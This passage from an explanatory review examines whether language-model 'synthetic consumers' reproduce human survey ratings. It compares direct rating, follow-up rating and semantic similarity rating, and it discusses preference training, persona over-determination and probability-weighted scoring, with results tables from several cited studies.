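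For each participant, Maier and colleagues created a synthetic respondent with the same known characteristics and sampled two answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The models received the slide as an image in some runs and only its text in others.

The table gives the results for full personas at a temperature of 0.5, with SSR averaged over all six anchor sets. The last column is the SD of the product averages, which measures how strongly a panel distinguished between products.

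| Model and material | Method | KS similarity | Correlation attainment | Average rating | SD of product averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | – | – | – | 4.0 | .2 |
| GPT-4o, image | Direct | .26 | 81.7% | 2.96 | .11 |
| | Follow-up | .72 | 84.7% | 3.67 | .55 |
| | SSR | .88 | 90.2% | 3.77 | .31 |
| GPT-4o, text only | Direct | .36 | 89.6% | 2.96 | .45 |
| | Follow-up | .64 | 69.2% | 3.39 | .79 |
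| | SSR | .84 | 82.5% | 3.63 | .42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | Direct | .39 | 80.2% | 3.17 | .40 |
| | Follow-up | .59 | 92.1% | 3.33 | .75 |
| | SSR | .80 | 90.6% | 3.51 | .42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | Direct | .45 | 67.5% | 3.28 | .50 |
| | Follow-up | .62 | 73.5% | 3.57 | .86 |
| | SSR | .80 | 73.0% | 3.52 | .45 |

The KS similarities are the best evidence for the view. In all four combinations of model and material, follow-up ratings were closer to the human distribution than direct ratings, and SSR ratings were closer still. The follow-up results matter most here because they involve no embeddings or anchors. With images, GPT-4o's KS similarity rose from .26 to .72 when it wrote a short answer before choosing a digit.

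Both hugobowne and Popular AI's *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (2026) quote the rise from .26 to .88, which is the largest in the table. In the other three combinations, switching from direct rating to SSR raised KS similarity by .35 to .48, which is still a large gain.

Raising the temperature did not have a similar effect. An increase from 0.5 to 1.5 raised the KS similarity of direct ratings by .03 at most. One reason may be that the software sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. If the model gave "3" a probability of more than 90%, every sampled answer would be a "3", even if other digits had some probability. Part of the bunching could therefore come from the sampling settings rather than the request for a number.

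### Direct ratings were too low

The direct ratings in this study were too unfavourable, although language models have a reputation for rating too favourably. The average in each of the eight direct runs (two models, two kinds of material and two temperatures) was between 2.95 and 3.28, while people averaged 4.0. Written answers raised the averages, so the study is evidence that free-text elicitation can correct ratings that are too low and too uniform. It did not test whether the method corrects overly favourable ratings, because the direct ratings did not have that bias.

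The low average accounts for much of GPT-4o's poor KS similarity. In the example from the first section, a panel that only answers "3" scores .25, almost the same as GPT-4o's .26. A panel that only answers "4" has just as little variety but scores .64. If the real surveys resemble that example, adding one point to every direct rating would have produced more than half of SSR's improvement without any free-text answers. This adjustment requires knowing the human average in advance, whereas SSR runs without it. Gemini's follow-up ratings, at .59 and .62, score slightly below the panel that only answers "4".

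Even with SSR, the averages stayed 0.2 to 0.5 points below the human ones. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because synthetic consumers show less of the positivity bias found in human panels, and they cite critical answers such as GPT-4o's remark that a product seemed "a bit too high-end for my needs and budget". They may be right, but the study has no sales figures to confirm it.

The researchers' other argument for reduced positivity bias is that synthetic product averages were more spread out than human ones. Only GPT-4o's direct ratings of images varied less between products than people's ratings did. In every other run in the table, the SD of the product averages was at least 1.5 times the human value, and about three to four times for follow-up ratings. Maier and colleagues hope this wider range will help companies tell good ideas from bad ones.

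A wider range does not by itself improve the ranking, because multiplying every difference by three leaves the order of the products unchanged. Gemini's follow-up ratings of text had the widest range in the table but ranked products worse than most of the other runs. Exaggerated differences could also mislead a company that uses a fixed cutoff, such as a minimum average of 3.5, to decide which products to develop. If the human averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.0 and an SD of .2, nearly every product passes. More than half would fail with the mean of 3.33 and SD of .75 from Gemini's follow-up ratings of images, although those ratings ranked the products very well.

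### Rankings improved less

If direct ratings discard what the model could have expressed, they should rank products less accurately than written answers do. They did when the models were shown images, where SSR raised correlation attainment from about 82% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 80% to 91% for Gemini. But with text only, GPT-4o's direct ratings reached about 90%, compared with 83% for SSR and 69% for its follow-up ratings.

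The reason for the reversal is unclear. GPT-4o's direct ratings varied far more between products when it read the text alone (SD = .45) than with images (SD = .11). SSR did worse with text for both models, though it should have done better if the slides were just harder to read than plain text.

When GPT-4o rated images directly, its product averages clustered so tightly around 2.96 that nearly all of its answers must have been "3". The few other answers still followed people's preferences closely enough to reach 82% of the human–human correlation. Asking for a number therefore preserved most of the information useful to a company that only wants to know which of its ideas to develop further.

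These differences in ranking are also less certain than the differences in KS similarity. The attainments of 82% and 90% correspond to correlations of .66 and .72 with the human averages. With 57 products, a correlation of that size has a standard error of roughly .06 to .08, about as large as the gap. Both methods rated the same products, so some of the chance variation cancels out in the comparison, but another set of 57 products could plausibly narrow or reverse the gap. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's better ranking from direct ratings of text, where the correlations were .72 and .68.

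The 90% figure is also further from perfect than it looks. The two halves of the human sample correlated at about .80, so by the reasoning in the first section, a panel that knew the true product averages would reach about 112%. Popular AI also warns against reading the figure as the share of individual answers that the models got right or the share of actual purchases they predicted.

SSR and follow-up rating also differ less in ranking than in KS similarity. SSR ranked products better with GPT-4o, but follow-up rating ranked them slightly better with Gemini, for both images and text. Gemini's results therefore give little reason to prefer SSR when only the order of the products matters.

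### Panels without personas

Maier and colleagues repeated some runs without telling the model anything about the person it was supposed to be. In these runs, the written answers produced the following ratings, again at a temperature of 0.5 and, for SSR, averaged over all anchor sets.

| Model and material | Method | KS similarity | Correlation attainment | Average rating | SD of product averages |
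|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text only | Follow-up | .57 | 41.2% | 4.61 | .51 |
| | SSR | .91 | 47.4% | 3.92 | .14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | Follow-up | .62 | 58.0% | 4.26 | .58 |
| | SSR | .91 | 57.4% | 3.90 | .26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | Follow-up | .67 | 64.3% | 4.25 | .34 |
| | SSR | .91 | 15.5% | 3.94 | .08 |

Without personas, the follow-up ratings do show a positivity bias. GPT-4o's averaged 4.61, more than half a point above the human average, compared with 3.39 with personas. Removing the persona moved the average by 1.22 points, while switching from direct to follow-up rating with personas had moved it by only 0.43. The answer format alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model's ratings are too high or too low.

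SSR rated the same favourable text 3.92, close to the human average. Its KS similarity of .91 was higher than in any SSR run with personas in the earlier table, but its rankings were much worse. This is close to the first section's example of a panel that answers realistically but in the same way for every product.

Gemini's answers to the images are the extreme case. With SSR, the product averages had an SD of only .08 and reached 15.5% of the human–human correlation. Follow-up ratings of those answers reached 64.3%, so the text evidently contained information about the products that SSR missed. Even the best single anchor set raised SSR's attainment to only 50%.

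All of the direct runs used full personas, so the study can't show whether a model without a persona would also bunch its direct ratings around 3 or would rate everything favourably, as it did in its free-text answers. If its direct ratings were favourable, the low averages would look more like an effect of the personas than of the request for a number.

The personas affected the answers in realistic ways. According to hugobowne, synthetic respondents with low incomes were less willing to buy premium products, and purchase intent peaked in middle age, as it did among people. Wiecki said these patterns convinced him the effect was real. Maier and colleagues found that the models reproduced differences by age and income quite well but were inconsistent on gender, region and ethnicity. They showed these patterns for SSR, so the results support the claim that the synthetic consumers are realistic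 more than the claim that asking for a number distorts their answers.

### A conventional model for comparison

Maier and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary statistical model could do the same job. They trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the human ratings from 28 of the surveys and used it to predict the ratings in the other 29. They repeated this with 300 random divisions of the surveys and evaluated GPT-4o's ratings of images on the same kind of test set.

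| Method | Correlation attainment | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 64.6% | .80 |
| Follow-up rating | 83.2% | .72 |
| SSR | 88.3% | .88 |

GPT-4o ranked the products much better than LightGBM, although it had seen none of the human ratings. But GPT-4o had seen the slides, while LightGBM had only each product's category, price tier and concept source, along with five demographic facts about each participant. LightGBM could distinguish two mid-priced mouthwashes from the same source only by who took part in the surveys. The comparison shows that reading the product description helps a lot. It did not include direct ratings, so it provides no evidence about them.

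LightGBM scored higher on KS similarity than follow-up ratings did, and about as high as Gemini with SSR in the main runs. A company that has a few dozen surveys in the same category can therefore get fairly realistic distributions without a language model.

### Tuning and scope

The researchers adjusted their anchors by hand for these 57 surveys and concede that nobody knows how well they would work on other surveys. Wiecki estimated that the team tried "eight or ten" versions of the prompts. They also tested other models, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, before choosing the two that gave the most consistent responses. The results in the tables are therefore probably somewhat better than a new user should expect.

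Tuning is more likely to have inflated the KS similarities than the rankings. The anchors never mention a particular product, so rewording them can do little to improve how the method ranks one body wash against another. But it can easily move all the products up or down the scale together, and much of the error in the direct ratings was their distance from the human average of 4.0. The follow-up ratings use no anchors, so their smaller gain in KS similarity is the safer estimate of the effect of writing an answer first.

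Maier and colleagues tried SSR on one other survey question, "How relevant is this concept for you?", using Gemini, images and full personas. They had to write three new sets of anchors because a sentence about buying cannot represent a degree of relevance. A survey with 20 different questions could require new sets for each one, and someone would have to check their wording. The team still lists relevance, satisfaction and trust among the scales to which future work might extend the method.

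Both of the authors' employers have an interest in the study's success. PyMC Labs promotes a "Synthetic Consumers Platform" built on the research, and Colgate-Palmolive could save money on consumer panels. But the team published its code and included the runs that went badly in its tables. Co-author Nina Rismal of PyMC Labs limits the claim to "specific conditions" and "well-defined contexts" in Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*.

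One of those conditions is familiarity with the subject. Maier and colleagues warn that SSR cannot supply preferences for products rarely discussed in the training data. A model can still write a fluent answer about such a product, and SSR will turn it into a plausible distribution. Fluent answers can be wrong even about familiar products. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) compared people's reasons for accepting or rejecting three sunscreens with reasons from language models. The models often repeated selling points that the person had rejected.

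## The view that the distortion lies in the model and carries into its text

Free-text elicitation can recover only the opinions that the model writes down. Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers would reject a new shampoo, but all 100 synthetic respondents write some version of "Sounds nice, I'd probably try it". No method of turning these answers into ratings can identify the 40 that should have been rejections. On this view, if training or the persona prompt makes a model agreeable and uniform, its free-text answers will be too, so changing the answer format won't help much.

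This point is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. A rating that depends only on a text can't contain more information about the respondent than the text does. The ratings can still be made to look realistic, but that doesn't identify the shoppers who would say no. SSR produces some variety even from 100 identical answers, and a researcher who knows the human average can shift the ratings to match it.

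Calibration against human data has limits as well. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that combines outputs from several personas, prompts and models, using weights that bring the combined result close to a human benchmark. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result stays within the range of the original outputs. If the average rating in every output lies between 4.3 and 4.7, the combined average cannot be 4.0.

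The argument therefore depends on whether models' written opinions really are too agreeable and too uniform, and on what makes them so.

### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to assign rewards that predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce high-reward answers. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the base model.

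Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward for an answer y as

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y),

where p(y) is the base model's probability of producing that answer. A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, the more typical one gets the higher reward.

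To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of .57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and .65 when GLM 4.5 did. Matching on correctness doesn't control for other qualities, though. Typical answers may also be clearer, and annotators may have rewarded that.

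*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what such a reward does to a model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model that training aims for produces answers with probabilities proportional to

p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only p(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. This is often the case with opinions, since "I'd buy it" is no better an answer than "I wouldn't". Suppose a base model produces a favourable reaction with probability .6, an unsure one with .3 and a hostile one with .1. With γ = 2 these become .78, .20 and .02. With γ = 5 the favourable reaction has a probability of .97 and the hostile one is close to zero. The value of γ for survey answers is unknown. The estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because they come from the average log-probability per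 token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues instead that the usual form of the penalty makes models overweight majority opinions. A calculation with the same formula shows how this could happen without any typicality bias. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and 60% of annotators prefer the first. The standard reward model represents this as a reward gap of log(.6/.4). With β = .1, the trained model gives the first answer (.6/.4)^10, or about 58, times as often as the second, so a 60–40 split among annotators becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers.

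Both explanations predict uniform answers, but not favourable ones. The typical reaction to a new mouthwash may well be lukewarm, and sharpening would then produce a panel of lukewarm respondents. To explain a positivity bias, we must also assume that annotators reward pleasant answers or that favourable reactions were already the most common in the base model. The HelpSteer test didn't measure pleasantness. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier findings that preference-trained models lean toward socially desirable survey answers. Their own synthetic respondents were more politically engaged and more worried about the climate than real people, but they say they cannot attribute this to preference training with their design.

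There is better evidence that post-training narrows the choice between options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options. The post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the log-probabilities of the two leading options differed by more than 14, which makes the first more than a million times as likely as the second. Doubling the temperature would halve a gap of 14 to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1. A comparison with base models pointed to post-training as the source. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the concentration on one option increased at every stage of post-training.

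### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

If post-training removes minority opinions, it should distort answers most on questions that divide people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions from 20 datasets of human answers. On its scale, a score of 100 means the model reproduced the human distribution exactly, and 0 means it did no better than an even spread over the options.

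Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more varied, with a correlation of −.94, and on the most divisive questions post-training made the models worse. The effect changed from a gain to a loss at a normalised entropy of about .8, where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means answers are spread evenly. The example human distribution in the first section, with most answers at 4 and 5, has a normalised entropy of .80, so on a product question like that one, post-training would on average neither help nor hurt.

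Hu and colleagues also split the overall effect of post-training on scores into two parts. Post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' answers.

The comparison has a weakness, because the models differed in how they were measured as well as in their training. The researchers read the base models' probabilities for the answer letters, but asked the post-trained models to state a percentage for each option. A base model that knows little about a question may also spread its probability widely, which looks like skill when people are divided. The best base model scored only 15.9, so some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions could come from ignorance.

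Other results fit more directly with the idea that some opinions are missing from the models. On questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often matched human responses less closely than an even spread across the answer options would. Preference training discourages models from expressing such views, but a simulated population needs some people who hold them.

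*SimBench* used only multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether the narrowing reaches written answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that. The researchers had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model answered each question 100 times in free text, without seeing the options, and another language model then matched each text to one of the four options. The researchers followed this procedure for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, and once with no group specified.

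The table gives the average results. The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution, so lower is better. An even spread over the four options has a distance of .271. The overlap is the share of two-word sequences that a pair of answers has in common.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Overlap, base | Overlap, post-trained |
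|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | .263 | .458 | .017 | .238 |
| Olmo 3 7B | .248 | .372 | .014 | .142 |
| Olmo 3 32B | .274 | .427 | .020 | .159 |

The post-trained models' texts overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' texts, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. More importantly, the opinions in the post-trained models' texts were further from people's opinions than an even spread would have been. Grief-Albert and colleagues also read the probabilities of the answer letters for several sizes of Qwen3, and the base version did better at every size. The distortion therefore appeared in both formats, which is expected if it lies in the model but hard to explain if it comes from asking for a number.

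Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained ones were instructed to simulate a survey participant. Between 13% and 21% of the base models' texts were unusable and were excluded. The model that matched texts to options agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample, and it assigned each text to a single option, which SSR does not. These problems seem too small to explain differences of .12 to .20 in distance. However, the models tested were small by current standards, and leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the models that market researchers use.

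### Favourable training text

Models learn about products largely from text that people write to sell or recommend them. If favourable reviews and advertising outnumber complaints, a model might write favourable opinions even before preference training. Testing this conjecture would require training models on different mixtures of reviews, or at least comparing what base and post-trained models write about the same products. The available studies measure the tone and variety of model-written answers but do not trace the sources of either.

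Model text does seem to be more positive in tone than human text. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared answers by people and by persona-prompted models, using a dictionary that rates how happy each word sounds. The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. The models wrote "harmony" and "support" more often, and "violence", "failure" and "corruption" less often. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites two further studies that found more positive sentiment in model text. However, text can use more cheerful words without expressing a more favourable opinion. Someone who writes that they support stricter rules on corruption and someone who complains about corruption may want the same thing.

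*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured the variety of answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The model-written answers apparently came from survey participants who had used a chatbot, not from synthetic respondents. Their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of .535 with one another, compared with .347 for human answers.

The models' answers were also longer than people's, with a median of 31 words against 12, and typically mentioned four themes rather than one. Two thorough answers will share more content than two short ones, so a lack of opinions doesn't explain all of the extra similarity. But the balance of opinion also differed, as 29.6% of people's answers asked for their data to be deleted, against 11.1% of the models' answers. A better method of converting the models' answers into ratings of how much people want deletion couldn't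 have recovered the missing demands.

### Personas that settle the answer

The persona prompt could also make answers too uniform if the model infers what a person with the given age, income and values would typically think and gives that answer every time. Real people who fit the same description can hold many different opinions.

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. As reported in the first section, their personas accounted for far more of the variance in synthetic answers than in human ones. The models relied heavily on the persona line closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the line about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in those of people, for whom the country they lived in mattered more.

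The synthetic answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile than with the answer of the person it described. The researchers used a regression to predict each person's answer from the 31 persona attributes. Gemini's answers correlated .59 with these predictions and only .28 with people's actual answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were .55 and .26. People's own answers correlated .44 with the predictions.

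These correlations can't show that the persona lines cause the answers, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,000 personas. For each question, they removed the three lines that mattered most to GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance explained by the persona fell from .427 to .230 of the human variance, and more than half of the answers changed, compared with about 30% when they repeated the unchanged prompt. With less information, the model also gave less varied answers, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

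Asking repeatedly didn't restore the missing variety either. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times as the same persona, the variance between its answers was 12% of the variance among real people that personas don't explain.

Other survey data show a similar pattern. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with people's answers in the 2024 General Social Survey. The models' answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's, and the personas' traits explained more of the correlation. Suchecki and Florès found that their models' answers to 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people's.

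Every answer in Suchecki and Florès's study was a choice from a fixed list, so the study doesn't show whether over-determination carries into text. It plausibly does, because the model processes the persona before it writes anything. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' free-text answers, post-trained models made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as in the human data, while base models made them about 70% as large. A model that infers a typical opinion from group membership would exaggerate the differences as the post-trained models did.

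Over-determination can push ratings up or down. For example, a persona with little money may object to the price of every product, which would make ratings too low. This would fit the personal-care study, where GPT-4o's follow-up ratings were more than a point higher without personas.

### The Nuremberg soft-drink test

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions tested whether SSR corrects ratings that are too favourable, which Maier and colleagues did not. *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 461 Americans who regularly buy soft drinks, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The survey covered four well-known brands (Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Sprite and 7UP) and four less familiar ones (Dry, Moxie, Blue Sky and Orangina).

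GPT-4o answered as a digital twin of each participant. Each persona gave the participant's age, gender, education, occupation, financial situation, location, ethnicity and language, but nothing about what the person liked to drink. Participants and twins chose the brands they knew, would consider and bought, then rated each chosen brand on four seven-point items, such as quality and how likely they were to recommend it.

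The twins matched people's brand choices about 79% of the time, but they chose the well-known brands too often. Like people, they rated well-known brands above the others, but their direct ratings were too positive for both kinds, especially the well-known ones. Their ratings varied less than the human ratings and differed from them by an average of 1.2 points. Positivity bias probably doesn't account for all of that difference, because the average also includes ordinary misses in either direction.

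For the SSR version, a language model wrote the anchor statements as well as the answers. In one statement for 5, the respondent would probably recommend the company but was "not entirely convinced". The resulting ratings were more spread out than the direct ones, but they still varied less than people's and overestimated how much people liked the brands. Kaiser and colleagues call the method "an improvement, but not a replacement for real data".

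This is the best evidence that a positivity bias can persist when a model answers in free text. The twins' written answers were evidently favourable enough to keep the ratings too high, which a bias in choosing digits doesn't explain. The evidence also comes from the same model that Maier and colleagues used, on a subject at least as familiar as toothpaste.

But the test did not use SSR in its original form. Kaiser and colleagues gave each answer the single scale point whose anchors were most similar to it, instead of spreading it over the scale. The favourable answer worked through in the previous section was most similar to the anchor for 5, so their version would rate it 5, while the original version gave it a mean of 4.09. The original method would therefore probably have produced more varied and less favourable ratings from the same texts. Part of the remaining error may come from the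 conversion rather than from GPT-4o's opinions.

The stronger bias toward famous brands fits the conjecture about favourable training text, since far more people write about Coca-Cola than about Moxie. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model has learned that famous brands are popular and makes every twin like them, whatever the tone of its training data. GPT-4o had only demographic details to distinguish one cola drinker from another, which gave it little basis for varying their tastes.

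### Stable answers that miss the human ones

If the distortion comes from the model, it should recur whenever someone repeats the survey. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a test by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues. They ran a 123-variable survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. Alongside three human samples, they generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and checked how often each kind of sample reproduced its earlier results.

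| Way of generating the sample | Share of consistency checks passed |
|---|---|
| All respondents in one prompt | .59 |
| One respondent after another | .75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then a larger sample based on them | .86 |
| Human samples | .87 |

The best synthetic samples were almost as repeatable as the human ones, but average agreement with the human answers was below .50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. The more elaborate procedures improved this agreement much less than they improved repeatability.

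Random noise therefore can't be the main reason for the mismatch, and a larger synthetic sample wouldn't remove it. The study doesn't show where the stable error comes from, and it is compatible with both views, because a habit of choosing certain digits would also recur every week. The main lesson is that a repeatable synthetic result isn't necessarily accurate.

### Frank criticism and richer personas

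The best evidence against this view comes from Maier and colleagues' data. As the previous section described, some of their synthetic consumers criticised the products, and GPT-4o's written answers to the slides showed differences between products that were mostly missing from its direct ratings, so preference training had not made its text uniformly agreeable.

Critical answers can still be stereotyped. If every low-income persona complains about the price, the panel's answers include criticism and vary overall, but personas with the same income disagree too little. Maier and colleagues compared averages and distributions, which can look right even when the complaints come from the wrong personas.

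Defenders of synthetic respondents can also argue that the uniformity comes from personas with too little detail. Kaiser and colleagues suggest adding psychological traits and behaviour to the personas, and giving the model outside material such as product reviews. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) tested part of this idea by giving three chatbots demographic details, interview material or both. Answers generally varied more when the prompts contained more information, but still far less than people's. Claude gave more diverse answers when it had the interviews, and Gemini when it had only the demographics.

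More varied answers don't necessarily match the right people better. In the study of 19 digital-twin experiments described earlier, richer data made the twins differ more from one another, but Suchecki and Florès report that the twins' accuracy was .748 with full personas and .746 with demographics alone. Florès analyzed twins from the same dataset and found an accuracy of .757 with 500 of the person's own answers and .765 without them. Suchecki and Florès suspect that each added detail gives the model another cue to base a typical answer on. They note one promising exception, in which models given two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey better than models given only demographics. What people say in an interview may matter more than the number of facts in a persona.

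## The view that the loss comes from taking one answer instead of a distribution

A synthetic panel can be too uniform even if the model's estimates of public opinion are accurate. Suppose a model estimates that someone with a given profile would rate a product 4 with probability .39, 5 with probability .36, and lower than 4 with probability .25. If it always gives the most likely answer, every synthetic respondent with that profile answers "4", even though the model's estimate gave the other ratings a combined probability of .61.

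On this view, the remedy is to keep the probability of each rating. SSR does this indirectly, by turning each written answer into a distribution. A researcher could also read the probabilities of the answer tokens or ask the model to state the probabilities. Both take less computation, because the model doesn't have to write an opinion first.

### Why best guesses bunch

Suppose people's ratings have an SD of 1.0 and personas explain 5% of their variance. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the expected answer for each persona, E[Y | X] in the first section's notation. The variance between these expected answers is .05 × 1.0² = .05, so their SD is √.05, or .22. A panel that gave this forecast for every persona would have the right average but less than a quarter of the human spread. This narrowing is regression to the mean in the strict sense, and it involves no bias.

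The figure of 5% is realistic for some tasks. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that persona variables explain less than 10% of the variance in people's answers on many text-labelling tasks. Even perfect forecasts from the 31 attributes in Suchecki and Florès's personas would have only .44 of the SD of the human answers.

Rounding makes the bunching worse. If the expected answers follow a bell curve around 4.0 with an SD of .22, more than 97% of them round to "4". The rounded panel's KS similarity with the first section's example distribution is about .65, almost the same as if everyone had answered "4".

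Predicting the most likely answer instead of the average gives the most exact matches, but it can exaggerate differences between groups and remove the variation within them. Suppose 40% of one group would answer "4" and 35% would answer "5", while in another group the shares are 37% and 38%. If the other answers are equally common in both groups, the groups' averages differ by only 0.03 points. But the most likely answer is "4" in the first group and "5" in the second, so predicting it for every member puts the groups a full point apart.

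Suchecki and Florès found this combination, and they describe the model as a judge who infers an answer from a few cues rather than a randomly drawn respondent. They calculated that noise in survey answers would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to fully explain why human answers look less predictable than GPT-5-mini's.

Conventional statistical predictions vary too little as well. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Taiwanese election survey to predict people's answers to 14 questions. They gave the language models each person's demographics, their answers to 28 other questions and the overall distribution of answers to each target question. They also trained a random forest on about 960 other respondents. The last column gives the SD of the predictions divided by the SD of people's answers.

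| Method | Exact matches | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | .38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | .72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | .84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | .85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | .67 |

The random forest has no preference training and no tendency to favor particular digits, yet its predictions had only 72% of the human SD. Ku and colleagues conclude that part of the compression comes from predicting people's answers from limited information. They also say that two of the language models preserved diversity better than the random forest did. However, those models were less accurate, so some of their extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

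Predicting individuals and reproducing a population are different goals. As *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out, a model could produce exactly the right set of answers but assign them to the wrong people. The best individual predictions also make a poor copy of the population, so a researcher who wants a realistic distribution should not ask for best guesses.

This argument explains compression better than it explains a shifted average, such as the low one in Maier and colleagues' direct ratings.

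### Heaped scores and probability weighting

If the discarded probabilities are informative, using them should improve ratings without changing the model. Researchers have tested this mainly on models that score texts.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models rate political texts from 1 to 9. The models rated survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. The scores were heaped on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8.

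Heaping may partly reflect the numbers in the training text. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each. This explanation also fits the view that asking for a number causes the distortion, but probability weighting still asks for a number and changes only how the researcher reads the answer.

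A probability-weighted score is the average of the scale points, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens:

score = Σ r × P(r) / Σ P(r), with both sums taken over the scale points r.

The division is necessary because some probability goes to tokens that aren't on the scale, such as the first word of a sentence. In this invented example on a five-point scale, two texts have the same most likely score:

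| | P("2") | P("3") | P("4") | P("5") | Other tokens | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | .02 | .10 | .60 | .18 | .10 | 4 | 4.04 |
| Text B | .08 | .25 | .50 | .07 | .10 | 4 | 3.62 |

For text A, the weighted sum is 3.64 and the scale points have a total probability of .90, so the score is 3.64 / .90 = 4.04. The weighted scores differ by .42, a difference that the single answers don't show.

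Licht and colleagues compared these scores with pairwise comparison, in which a model reads two texts and picks the more negative or more fearful one. They combined the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength z and sets the probability that text i beats text j at e^z(i) / (e^z(i) + e^z(j)). A text one unit stronger than another should win 73% of the time. The benchmark was human comparisons combined in the same way.

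Pairwise comparisons measured the texts better than unweighted scores did, but not better than weighted scores. With five scored examples in the prompt, the weighted scores from Qwen 2.5 72B had rank correlations of .87, .92 and .66 with the human benchmark on the three sets of texts, compared with .84, .87 and .56 for its pairwise comparisons. Weighted scoring also needs only one prompt per text, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts.

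Weighting can't help if the model gives nearly all the probability to one score. Llama 3.3 70B did this so often that its weighted scores for the advertisements stayed clustered. Without examples in the prompt, it ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen 2.5 72B (.89 against .91), but its typical error was more than twice as large (.29 against .13). Like the direct ratings of toothpaste and mouthwash, its scores reflected the order of the items better than the distances between them.

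*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives more direct evidence that single answers discard information. In its experiments, models judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The weighted average was more accurate than the single most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied for 17% of the pairs. The weighted averages identified the preferred reply in about 72% of these ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

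Wang and colleagues also found that asking for a brief written explanation first narrowed the distribution of scores. On a scale rescaled to 0–1, the average SD of GPT-4o's scores was .103 without an explanation and .039 with one. Once the model has written a line of argument, it mostly gives the score that follows from it. If the same happens with survey answers, follow-up ratings would lose some of the model's uncertainty before the answer is converted to a digit.

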